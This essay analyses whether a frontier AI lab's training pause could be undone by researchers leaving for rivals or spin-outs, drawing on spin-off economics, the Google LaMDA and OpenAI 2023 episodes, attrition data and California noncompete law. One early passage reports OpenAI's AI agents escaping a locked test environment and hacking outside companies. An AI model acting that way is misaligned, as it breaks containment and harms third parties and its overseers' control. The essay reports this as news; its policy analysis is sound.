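# Can an AI Company Pause Survive the Departure of Its Researchers?

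## How departing researchers could undo a company's restraint

Companies that build advanced AI sometimes exercise restraint by delaying a model's release, limiting what they use it for, or putting off training a stronger one. They usually do so because they think the model's abilities exceed their means of keeping it safe. A pause is restraint that stops or delays frontier training (the training of the most capable models) for a stated time, whether by one company or several together.

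A pause governs what a company does with its own computers. Its researchers can still resign and join a competitor or start their own company, taking much of what they learned with them. If they take the right knowledge, the work the company stopped may continue elsewhere, possibly with less care.

OpenAI paused AI development work twice in the summer of 2026. In July, it disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. It paused its model training in response, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, it paused some model work and slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in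 AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI still released Astra in early September.

### Why a leading lab would hold back

The incumbents are the companies that already train the most capable models when a pause begins. Many of their leaders worry about AI that builds AI. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines recursive self-improvement as the point where an AI system can design and develop its own successor without people. The self-improvement threshold comes earlier, when AI does enough of AI research to speed up its own progress sharply, even if people still choose the problems.

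Anthropic's figures suggest how near that may be. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Anthropic also gives each new model a small training program and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude's average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Claude was still well behind people at choosing which goals to pursue. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation.

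Restraint gives companies time to make such systems safe. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. Now, he argues, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies use it for alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards). In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported that the company can rely less and less on its main check on its models, which is reading the reasoning they write out as they work. He promised that OpenAI would, on its own, withhold further scaling "as needed".

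Neither of them proposes a long, complete stop. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and in the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. So any restraint incumbents choose for themselves is likely to be partial or fairly short, which affects how much a departing researcher could undermine it.

A company that pauses alone loses ground even if none of its researchers leave, because its rivals keep training. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the US government to support international tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to Anthropic's June paper, a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner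 is" but accomplish much less than a joint one.

Departing researchers could give rivals the paused lab's knowledge, in addition to the time those rivals gain from its pause. They could also weaken a pause that every existing company had joined by starting a new company that had not agreed to stop.

A company can move its researchers to safety work and lock them out of the training cluster, but its power to do so comes from the employment contract and mostly ends when they leave. Former employees still have a duty of secrecy, and in some places a noncompete clause can bar them from working for or founding a competitor for a time, but neither obliges them to observe the pause.

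### Three routes

Suppose that a lab of 200 researchers halts frontier training for six months, and that 20 of them leave, or say they will.

The 20 might join an existing rival that is still training. This is the fastest route, since the rival already has chips, money and working software, and the newcomers can be useful within weeks. Such moves are routine. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading labs as a tightly connected ecosystem that hires from one small pool of researchers. In July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. At about the same time, Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a startup she co-founded, and reportedly went back to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. Axios did not link any of these moves to a pause, and Weng cited her health and a wish for a more focused job, but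 the moves show how easily researchers can change labs.

Or the 20 might found a spin-out lab, a new AI company whose founders have left an existing one, with or without its consent. Anthropic began this way, when a group left OpenAI. A newer case is very close to the self-improvement threshold. Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta left Anthropic in December 2025, after about a year there, and started Mirendil, which plans to sell AI that does an AI researcher's job of designing experiments, evaluating models and running the next round of training. Mehta had built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for AI research. In June 2026 Mirendil announced that it had raised $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion (The Next Web, *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI*, 2026). It had no product and about 20 researchers and engineers, drawn from Anthropic, xAI, Google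 DeepMind and OpenAI. The founders did not leave over a pause, but investors were clearly willing to pay for the kind of knowledge that a pause near the threshold would try to contain.

The last possibility is that the 20 stay and circulate a letter, 130 colleagues sign it, and management restarts training in the second month. OpenAI's staff used this method in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Microsoft pledged to take everyone who wanted to come, and the company soon reinstated Altman under a new board, as PBS reported in *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*. That dispute was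 about who ran the company, but the staff could have used the same kind of letter to oppose a pause.

### Other ways that capability spreads

The leak at issue is the know-how that departing researchers carry from a lab that holds back to one that does not. Capability also spreads through channels that need no resignation:

- Published papers give a method to every lab at once, including labs that have never hired anyone from the authors' company.
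- Stolen model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model, give the thief that model but not necessarily the skill to build the next one.
- Open-weight models are ones whose developers put the weights online on purpose, for anyone to download and modify.
- Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, so the copier needs access to the outputs and no inside help.

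For some rivals, departing researchers may matter less than other ways of obtaining American advances. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months and attributed much of China's progress to distillation and to algorithms Americans had discovered. It estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

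A lab that stops advancing has less for others to distil or steal, which is one of the group's reasons for thinking that a slowdown in one country would slow the others too. But a pause could also spread the lab's knowledge if it prompts researchers to leave.

### Five conditions

Departures defeat a pause if a lab outside it reaches, with the leavers' help, the capability that the pause was holding off. For that to happen, all of the following have to be true:

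1. Researchers want to leave because of the pause.
2. The law lets them leave and do similar work elsewhere.
3. They carry something that the receiving lab lacks.
4. The receiving lab is outside the pause, and has the money and the compute (chips and data centre time) to use what they bring.
5. It gets there before the pause ends.

Breaking any one of these saves the pause from this threat, though of course not from rivals who would have got there unaided.

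A pause would not necessarily make researchers want to leave. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in August that OpenAI would lose even more of its researchers without one, Axios reported. A month later, Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic because, in Coxon's view, it was racing OpenAI towards systems that nobody could control. Axios covered the resignation in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. But some researchers think their skills will command a premium only until AI takes over more of the work, according to Axios, and six idle months could look very expensive to them. Researchers also often leave labs for ordinary reasons, and they would take their knowledge with them with or without a pause.

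The law may keep a departing researcher from taking a new job at all, as a valid noncompete does, or it may allow the job but forbid the use of particular secrets there. How effective either restriction is depends heavily on where the lab is.

Whether departing researchers bring a rival lab anything new depends as much on what the lab already knows as on what they know. If the rival already has the paused lab's method, it gains 20 good employees but no secret. If it has spent months stuck on a problem that the paused lab already solved, one person who remembers the solution might be worth more than the other 19. The researchers' knowledge also becomes outdated, because what they learned at their old lab dates from before the pause, and a rival that keeps training may move past it on its own.

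Where departing researchers can continue their work depends on which companies join the pause. If one lab stops alone, they can move to any competitor, and several competitors have compute on the same scale. If all the established labs stop together, the remaining options are spin-out labs, weaker companies and labs in countries that took no part, most of which would be short of chips.

People disagree about how much that shortage matters. Pachocki sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made in the course of scaling, and observes that meaningful progress on them tends to go with access to compute. Anthropic expects that under full recursive self-improvement the pace would depend on compute, or on how quickly AI systems found more efficient methods. On both views, whoever owns the data centres has the advantage. The Next Web drew a different lesson from Mirendil, that if AI can automate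 its own research, the incumbents' thousands of staff and years of accumulated knowledge no longer look like a permanent advantage. These positions are more compatible than they first appear, because automation could let a small team manage without a large staff, though the team would still need chips.

The effect of departures also depends on how long the pause lasts. In the example, a six-month pause is long enough for a rival that needs four months to turn the newcomers' knowledge into a stronger model, but too short for a spin-out lab that needs a year to raise money, rent chips and rebuild its software. Longer pauses are more exposed because they give slower routes time to work. A short pause may still be vulnerable if rivals are close. When Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American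 frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Researchers could hardly change jobs in six weeks, but a rival that close may not need much help from them.

All five conditions have to hold, so the threat is less likely than any one of them. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it did, the chance of all five would be about 17% (0.7^5). The 70% is invented for illustration, and the real chances probably rise together near the self-improvement threshold. A method that speeds up AI research gives departing researchers more useful knowledge to take with them, gives investors more reason to fund them, and shortens the time the receiving lab needs. Only one lab has to succeed, so the pause could fail even if each possible destination is unlikely to succeed.

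The five conditions apply less neatly to a threat to leave, because managers respond to what they expect to happen. They might restart training because they fear a rival that could never have used the staff in time. If they can see that one of the conditions fails, they can no longer use the excuse that the work will go ahead elsewhere anyway. But they would still face losing their staff, and a board that receives a letter like the one of November 2023 may give way for that reason alone.

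## Does holding back make researchers leave?

When employees quit an established company to found a competitor in the same industry, economists call the new company a spin-off. Klepper and Thompson report in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (2009) that at least a fifth of new entrants in many innovative industries are spin-offs, and that these tend to do better than other start-ups. They argue that many founders leave because they have lost a dispute over what their employer should do.

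Their evidence includes short histories of leading spin-offs in cars, semiconductors and lasers. Eight of nine leading car spin-offs grew out of disagreements. At Olds Motor Works, an early American carmaker, the head of sales and the chief engineer proposed a new four-cylinder car and left in 1906 when the owners dropped it at the last minute. Fairchild Semiconductor, Silicon Valley's first great chip company, produced 24 spin-offs, including two that began in 1961 after its head of research underestimated what integrated circuits could do.

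These histories start from companies that succeeded. They omit the engineers who lost an argument and stayed, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a disputed decision makes people leave.

### How disagreement turns into departure

Klepper and Thompson represent a company's strategy as a number, x. The best choice of x is θ, which nobody knows. The company is worth A − (x − θ)², where A is its value when x equals θ. Each manager has a best guess at θ, and the company sets x to the average of these guesses, weighted by each manager's influence. A manager whose guess differs from x by Δ thinks the company is giving up Δ² in value, and leaves as soon as Δ² reaches k, the cost of setting up a new company.

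Managers would end up agreeing if they shared all their evidence and knew how good each other's evidence was. In the model, one manager has better information than the rest, but the others cannot tell, so they give everyone's evidence equal weight. The better-informed manager gives their own evidence more weight, so the managers still disagree, and this can lead one to leave. Other economists have explained similar departures by assuming that managers are overconfident, so a manager who leaves may be wrong.

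Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0 on the dial means a complete halt to frontier training and 10 means full speed. A researcher with a tenth of the influence prefers 8 and the researcher's colleagues prefer 2, so the lab settles on 2.6. The gap is 5.4, which gives the researcher a loss of about 29, and the researcher will leave if k is 25. If the colleagues had preferred 4, the lab would have chosen 4.4, the loss would have been about 13, and the researcher would have stayed. Because the loss grows with the square of the gap, a moderate slowdown drives out far fewer people than a full stop. The researcher would also stay with half the influence, even if the colleagues preferred 2, because the lab would choose 5 and the loss would be only 9.

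A pause is a strong example of such disagreement. It changes the company's strategy a lot at once, and a few executives usually decide on it, so the people who run the training have little say. In the model, departures are also more likely when the best strategy is more uncertain at the outset. That applies to a pause, because nobody has much evidence yet about how dangerous the next AI model would be. Leaving is also fairly easy. Investors backed Mirendil before it had a product, and a researcher who joins an existing rival doesn't have to set up a company.

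The model also explains why spin-offs become more common after a takeover or a change of chief executive. Managers lose influence, so some leave at once, and less further disagreement is enough to make others leave later. If a pause has the same effect, some of the resignations it causes would come months after it begins.

Most models of spin-offs assume that the founders want to try something new. Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, also model founders who want to carry on with something old. When a company considers switching to a new technology, an employee who disagrees strongly enough will pay to start another company that uses the old one. Omnichrome, one of Klepper and Thompson's laser companies, began in much this way. Xerox gave up helium-cadmium lasers after an internal dispute, and some of its technical staff founded Omnichrome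 in 1982 to go on making them. Researchers from a paused lab would be in a similar position, and they could tell investors that the method already worked.

Two features of a pause should keep departures down. First, a researcher who fears the next AI model may support a pause even if it costs the company money, whereas the managers in Klepper and Thompson's model all want to maximize the company's value and disagree only about how to do it. Second, a pause is temporary, and a researcher who thinks the lab is wasting six months has less reason to leave than one who thinks it has taken the wrong course for good.

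People also leave companies that are expanding. *Entrepreneurial Spillovers from Corporate R&D* (Babina and Howell, 2018) used US Census data to show that when companies invest more in research, more of their employees leave for start-ups. So only departures beyond the usual number count against a pause.

### Status, shares and the threat to leave

The model leaves out that researchers also have careers and savings to protect. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from these concerns and considers conditional pauses, which a lab would begin if its models became dangerous enough.

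The author argues that a lab that stopped frontier training overnight would have to move many senior people into new roles and might leave others with little to do. The change would be hardest on capabilities researchers, who work to make models more able. They often have the highest status in the lab and long tenure, so they could rally their colleagues against the decision. The author would not be surprised by a backlash as large as the one at OpenAI in 2023. These researchers also have the skills and inside information that would help a rival most. Managers who expect to lose them have a strong reason never to pause, and labs that pause anyway lose staff to labs that do not. Those rivals then get closer to the dangerous level themselves, and any of them might fail to stop there.

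The author admits knowing almost nothing about how the labs govern themselves, and assumes they have no real plans for a pause. One commenter replied that Anthropic's safety policy did include a commitment to plan for one. Another thought the disruption would be smaller than the post suggests, because people who run servers or clean data could do the same work for safety projects. On that view, a pause would mainly upset a fairly small number of researchers, who are unfortunately also the people whose departure would matter most.

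Pay could also affect whether researchers stay. Labs pay their staff partly in shares, which are a claim on future profits, and those profits would shrink if the lab stopped capabilities research. Competition for staff in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026).

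A fall in the share price gives researchers a reason to oppose a pause, but whether it also gives them a reason to resign depends on whether they already own their shares or must stay to receive them. Suppose a researcher owns $4 million of shares outright and will receive another $4 million of shares over two years if they stay. If a pause halves the price, the researcher loses $2 million on the shares they own whether they stay or go, so that loss is no reason to leave. But the shares they would receive by staying are now worth only $2 million, so a rival can replace them for half as much. Lower share prices therefore make it cheaper to hire people away from a paused lab, which is one argument for buying back shares or offering paid leave.

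Researchers who leave can also keep a large stake in their old company. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, left in 2024. Two years later he testified that his stake was worth about $7 billion, Republic World reported. A researcher with even a small fraction of that would lose money if a new employer overtook the old one, although shares in the new employer might more than make up for the loss.

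### Google's unreleased chatbot

Google provides the clearest case of researchers leaving because a company held back. In about 2018 Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, started a chatbot as a side project. Google first described it publicly in a 2020 paper, which called it Meena. The team wanted to release it, if only in a limited form. Google's leaders refused because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on it until 2020.

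Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the transformer (the design behind modern language models), then joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* recounts that De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to give outside researchers access, to build LaMDA into its voice assistant, and later to offer a public demo. Google experimented with the assistant but would not offer the demo. When the two prepared to leave, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, personally asked them to stay and continue the work, without promising to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated their start-up that November. Its chatbot service, Character.AI, opened to the public in September 2022.

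The two told colleagues they were frustrated that they couldn't release their chatbot to the public. They told The Spokesman-Review, in *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*, that they had left to put the technology into as many hands as possible. Before leaving, they had spent more than a year trying to persuade Google. *A General Theory of Employee Entrepreneurship* (Ganco, Kaul and Raffiee, 2018) cites growing evidence that employees often take an idea to their employer and leave when it shows no interest. A lab that pauses may therefore hear from its unhappy researchers well before they resign.

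Former Google employees also founded Cohere and Adept, among other AI start-ups. According to industry insiders cited in The Spokesman-Review, people left partly because corporate labs had become more closed under pressure to deploy AI responsibly.

But Google was only holding back a release and never stopped the research. Pichai's offer would have let Shazeer and De Freitas keep improving LaMDA, but they could not give it to users while at Google. A pause in training could leave a lab free to sell its existing models, so it might bother people like them less than a blocked release does, and bother people who mainly want to build the next model more.

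Safety was also only one of Google's reasons for holding back, and Google's caution may have been only one of Shazeer's reasons for leaving. Google's executives also worried about the company's reputation and its search advertising. Kahn (2026), in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind, some question if the lab can*, tentatively credits Shazeer with an anonymous memo that called Google too bureaucratic and slow, as well as too averse to risk.

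Character.AI grew quickly, raising about $150 million (Fortune, 2024) and reaching a valuation of $1 billion (NBC Chicago). In August 2024 Google hired both founders back, in a deal that included a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology. About 30 of Character.AI's roughly 130 employees went with them, and the company stopped developing its own models, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*.

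Shazeer stayed for less than two years. On 18 June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. By then he was helping to lead work on Gemini, Google's main family of models. Google had been holding back when he first left, but this time it was racing to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. If his second departure had come during a pause, many people would have blamed the pause.

His first departure did not end Google's restraint either. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later dismissed, said that in May 2022 the company considered releasing a version of LaMDA and again decided against it. Google did not announce a public chatbot, Bard, until February 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT.

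### What OpenAI's staff were protesting about

The revolt at OpenAI in November 2023 is the best-known example of staff overruling a lab's board. Nearly all the employees signed a protest letter, and Altman was back five days after his dismissal, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* notes. The revolt is much weaker evidence of how staff would react to a pause than of their power over a board.

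InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reports that staff who signed the letter called the directors incapable of overseeing OpenAI and demanded new independent ones. The staff threatened to join a Microsoft subsidiary that Altman and Greg Brockman were to run.

People still dispute why the board dismissed Altman. Helen Toner, a director who voted for the dismissal, testified in 2026 in a trial over Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that she said there was no single cause, and described a pattern of behaviour that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever, then also a director, had written a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He connected this to safety, testifying that Altman's conduct did not help any grand goal, including the creation of safe AGI (artificial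 general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can), according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and, according to OpenAI's summary, concluded that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that some former directors later maintained that safety concerns had made the dismissal necessary, and that the new board cited the review to reject this. Both groups had their own conduct to defend. But even if the former directors are right about their motives, they had not ordered a pause, so the staff were not protesting against one.

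Some people signed the letter for Altman's return for reasons other than support for him. Sutskever had helped to remove Altman, but he testified that he signed to try to save the company from destruction. His fear was reasonable, because most of the staff were threatening to leave and the remaining directors had met with Anthropic to discuss a merger.

The revolt fits the pattern of spin-offs after a change of chief executive better than a dispute about restraint. The staff had a popular leader to follow, and another company had promised them all jobs. If a chief executive orders a pause, those who object will have to find another leader, although rivals would still be glad to hire them. A pause imposed by a board against the chief executive's wishes would be much more like the revolt of November 2023.

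### Researchers who want more caution

In 2026 many researchers at AI labs were asking to slow down, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that they want to go faster than their managers do.

Leaders of capabilities research, as well as safety specialists, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by 1,171 lab employees. These leaders include Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist. If leaders like these backed a pause, a researcher trying to organize a revolt would have few senior allies. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the US government gets involved.

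The statement asks for tools that would make it possible to slow the whole frontier, and someone could sign it while objecting to a pause that left their own employer behind. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed it, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Zeki Data, a British data company, tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. The signatories come to about 6% of that number, though the two groups do not match exactly and many people who agree with a statement never sign it. Even if a large majority at a lab favoured a pause, the lab could still lose enough people to help a rival.

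Jacob Coxon, a capabilities researcher, resigned from Anthropic because the lab was moving too fast. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model absorbs vast amounts of data, so he was among the researchers a halt in training would affect most. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because he thought it was the more cautious of the two, then resigned in September and decided to leave the industry. He thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. In February, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate if it paused alone.

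Coxon is one person, but several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns. Researchers elsewhere have used their bargaining power in the same direction. Curi reported that OpenAI employees say they helped push the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. An anonymous OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. That is almost the opposite of the LessWrong argument, though it is one investor's opinion.

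Amodei makes a similar claim from experience. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name such a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much it matters. Amodei also has an interest in believing that caution helps him recruit.

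Cautious researchers may also gather at cautious labs. Those labs would then lose fewer people when they pause, because the researchers who most want to go fast would already be working elsewhere, probably at labs less willing to join a pause.

### DeepMind's departures and its publication rules

The best numbers on who leaves come from Zeki's analysis of research and engineering staff, which relies on public information and so may miss some of them. At Google DeepMind, Zeki counted about 12 arrivals for every departure in the second quarter of 2023, but only about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, there were 3 arrivals per departure at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before the August 2026 analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

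Most of Anthropic's ratio of 22 could be due to growth rather than a reputation for caution that keeps people from leaving. Nolan reports that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has been growing by about 152% a year and DeepMind's by 27%. If each lab started a year with 1,000 people and lost 100 of them, Anthropic would have to hire 1,620 people to grow at its rate, and DeepMind 370. Their ratios of hires to departures would be about 16 and 4, even though their staff were equally likely to leave.

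Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that DeepMind's losses coincided with tighter rules on publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Zeki's researchers think these rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research. This is plausible, since the chance to publish had drawn many of them to the lab.

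But this is only a correlation, and DeepMind was changing in other ways at the time. Current and former employees told Fortune about large cash offers from rivals, low morale, and the attraction of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. They also described a shift from open-ended science to improving and selling Gemini. One former engineer said that people who thought they were joining a research lab "were asked to build products for Google". The two quarterly ratios also don't show whether the decline began before or after the new rules.

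The publication rules are not much like a pause, because DeepMind wanted to stop competitors from using its research and kept training new models. The employees were also frustrated with Google's position in the AI race, which may be more relevant. A lab that pauses alone chooses to fall behind, so it could lose people who want to work at the leading lab, even if they don't object to caution itself.

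### Anthropic's delay

OpenAI's halt in August 2026 lasted two weeks, hardly long enough for anyone to change jobs over it. Anthropic's delay is longer and affects more of the company's work. Pretraining of its next model was due to begin in November and will now start in January at the earliest. ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

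Amodei announced other limits in the same essay, on 30 November. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

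*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. They come from pretraining, reinforcement learning (a later stage that rewards a model for good results) and inference (running trained models). The LessWrong author worried about this group, but these people have new work to do. If Amodei is right about why people join Anthropic, some of them joined partly for its caution. By the logic of Klepper and Thompson's model, few of them should leave over the delay, since it is short, much of the company's research continues, and a small gap between what they want and what the company does gives them little reason to go.

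One commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the delay questioned whether Anthropic had given up much. The company may have just finished pretraining some models, the commenter suggested, and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the staff would have little to resent. Another commenter replied that the reassignments made it more than a delay, and counted them among several sacrifices.

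The delay did not obviously hurt the value of the staff's shares. Anthropic's stock rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45. But the stock had been trading for only 11 days, and other news may have moved it. The reaction to a six-week delay is also weak evidence of how investors would treat the open-ended halt the LessWrong commenter had in mind.

Neither ABC News nor Lotz mentions anyone resigning over the delay, but both published on the day of the announcement, before anyone who objected had much time to find another job. Later resignations will also be hard to interpret. If a tenth of researchers leave in a normal year, about one in a group of 100 would leave during any six weeks (100 × 0.1 × 6/52 ≈ 1.2). If they decide independently, the chance of four or more leaving in that time is only about 3%, so four departures to rivals would be a warning sign. But researchers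 often leave together. Nolan reported that when John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic in June, two of his colleagues on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, soon followed. Several people could leave a paused lab within a few weeks just because they wanted to keep working together.

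## California's ban on noncompetes and the places that allow them

A paused lab's location largely determines how soon a researcher who leaves can start work at a competitor. California voids almost all noncompetes, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where courts will enforce noncompetes they consider reasonable.

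### Section 16600

Under the common law, courts upheld a promise not to compete as long as it was reasonable. California adopted a stricter rule in 1872, which survives as section 16600 of the state's *Business and Professions Code*. With a few listed exceptions, a contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business is "to that extent void", so the rest of the contract can still stand.

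The drafters of California's 1872 ban thought that courts had begun to allow noncompetes to a "dangerous extent". Justice Liu wrote in *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen, Inc*, a 2020 California Supreme Court opinion, that the drafters objected to two decisions upholding agreements not to run competing boats.

The leading case on employees is Edwards v. Arthur Andersen (2008). Raymond Edwards had to sign a noncompete to become a tax manager in the accounting firm's Los Angeles office in 1997. It restricted the professional services he could perform for 18 months after leaving, according to the law firm Proskauer. He also promised not to solicit his office's clients for 12 months. When Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, it sold his unit to the bank HSBC, and he lost his job after refusing to sign away his legal claims. He sued, and the California Supreme Court held that the restrictions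 were void.

Edwards's noncompete let him keep working as an accountant but barred him from serving certain clients. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Supreme Court Affirms Ban on Noncompetition and Nonsolicitation Agreements* (2008) explains that federal judges had allowed such narrow restrictions in California, and that many employers relied on those rulings. The California Supreme Court rejected the approach entirely, so an AI lab could not save a noncompete by making it narrow. Even a clause that kept pretraining researchers from working on pretraining at two named rivals for three months would be void.

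*Ixchel* confirmed in 2020 that courts should strike down employee noncompetes without asking whether they are reasonable. But it held that restraints in contracts between businesses are void only if unreasonable. It also restated that a company may generally offer a competitor's staff more money if they are free to leave and it uses no unlawful methods. Most American employees work at will, meaning either side can end the job at any time. A paused lab therefore cannot sue a rival just for hiring its researchers away.

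### Contracts signed elsewhere

Employers in California kept asking staff to sign noncompetes that no court there would enforce. These agreements can still deter employees from leaving if they believe them to be enforceable. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), Starr, Prescott and Bishara found that noncompetes are associated with less movement between jobs even in states that do not enforce them.

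Two laws that took effect in January 2024 were meant to stop this. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1076* (2023) wrote the Edwards decision into section 16600, voiding employee noncompetes "no matter how narrowly tailored" unless an exception applies. The bill also made it unlawful to include one in an employment contract. Employers had until 14 February 2024 to notify current staff, and anyone who had worked for them since the start of 2022, in writing that any such clause was void.

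The same law extends section 16600 to contracts that the restrained person never signed. This could matter for a joint pause, because labs might want to promise not to hire each other's researchers, who would not be parties to the agreement. Such a promise would also risk an antitrust case like the one the US Justice Department brought in 2010 against Apple, Google and four other companies over agreements not to recruit each other's staff.

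The second law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023), concerns people who come to California from elsewhere. It makes any noncompete that is void under California law unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed". A former employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation. The employee can sue for damages or a court order, and recover legal fees if they win.

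Before the new law, California courts sometimes deferred to the law of the state where an employee had signed a noncompete, according to a commentary on JD Supra. FW Cook (2023), a pay consultancy, gives the example of an executive who signs a valid noncompete in Texas and then moves to a job in California. The new law is meant to free that executive. It would also apply to a DeepMind researcher who had signed in London and moved to San Francisco to join Anthropic. Google would take a risk by trying to enforce the clause, because it is a California company and the researcher could sue it there.

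But courts elsewhere do not have to follow California's ban. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, had a one-year noncompete under Massachusetts law. In 2024 he moved to California to work for a rival, Fanatics. A federal court in Massachusetts ordered him not to compete anywhere in the United States for a year, and that September an appeals court upheld the order in DraftKings v. Hermalyn, refusing to make an exception for California. A researcher who moves west to escape a noncompete might win in one court and lose in another, and that risk could be enough to make a rival wait before hiring.

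### Founders who sell

In California, someone who sells a business can validly promise the buyer not to compete with it. Without this exception to the ban, a founder could sell a company, open an identical one nearby and win back its customers. The exception, section 16601 in the California Legislature's *2005 California Business and Professions Code Sections 16600-16607* (2005), covers people who sell a business's goodwill (roughly, its reputation and customer relationships) or dispose of their whole ownership interest. It also covers the owners of a company that sells substantially all its operating assets together with its goodwill. The promise can last as long as the buyer carries on a similar business in the area, so it could outlast any pause that AI companies have proposed.

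In many recent deals, a large AI company licenses a startup's technology and hires its best people, but the startup continues to exist. Google made such a deal with Character.AI in 2024 and another with Contextual AI in May 2026. Google DeepMind agreed to pay Contextual about $100 million, license its technology and hire more than 20 of its researchers, including its chief executive, according to Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026).

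A licence on its own does not transfer the startup's goodwill or the founders' shares. If the founders keep some of their shares and the company keeps its assets, a noncompete in the deal may be void, as Edwards's was. The buyer would have a better case for enforcing it if it also bought all of the founders' shares. The Character.AI deal did not stop Noam Shazeer from leaving Google a second time, to join OpenAI.

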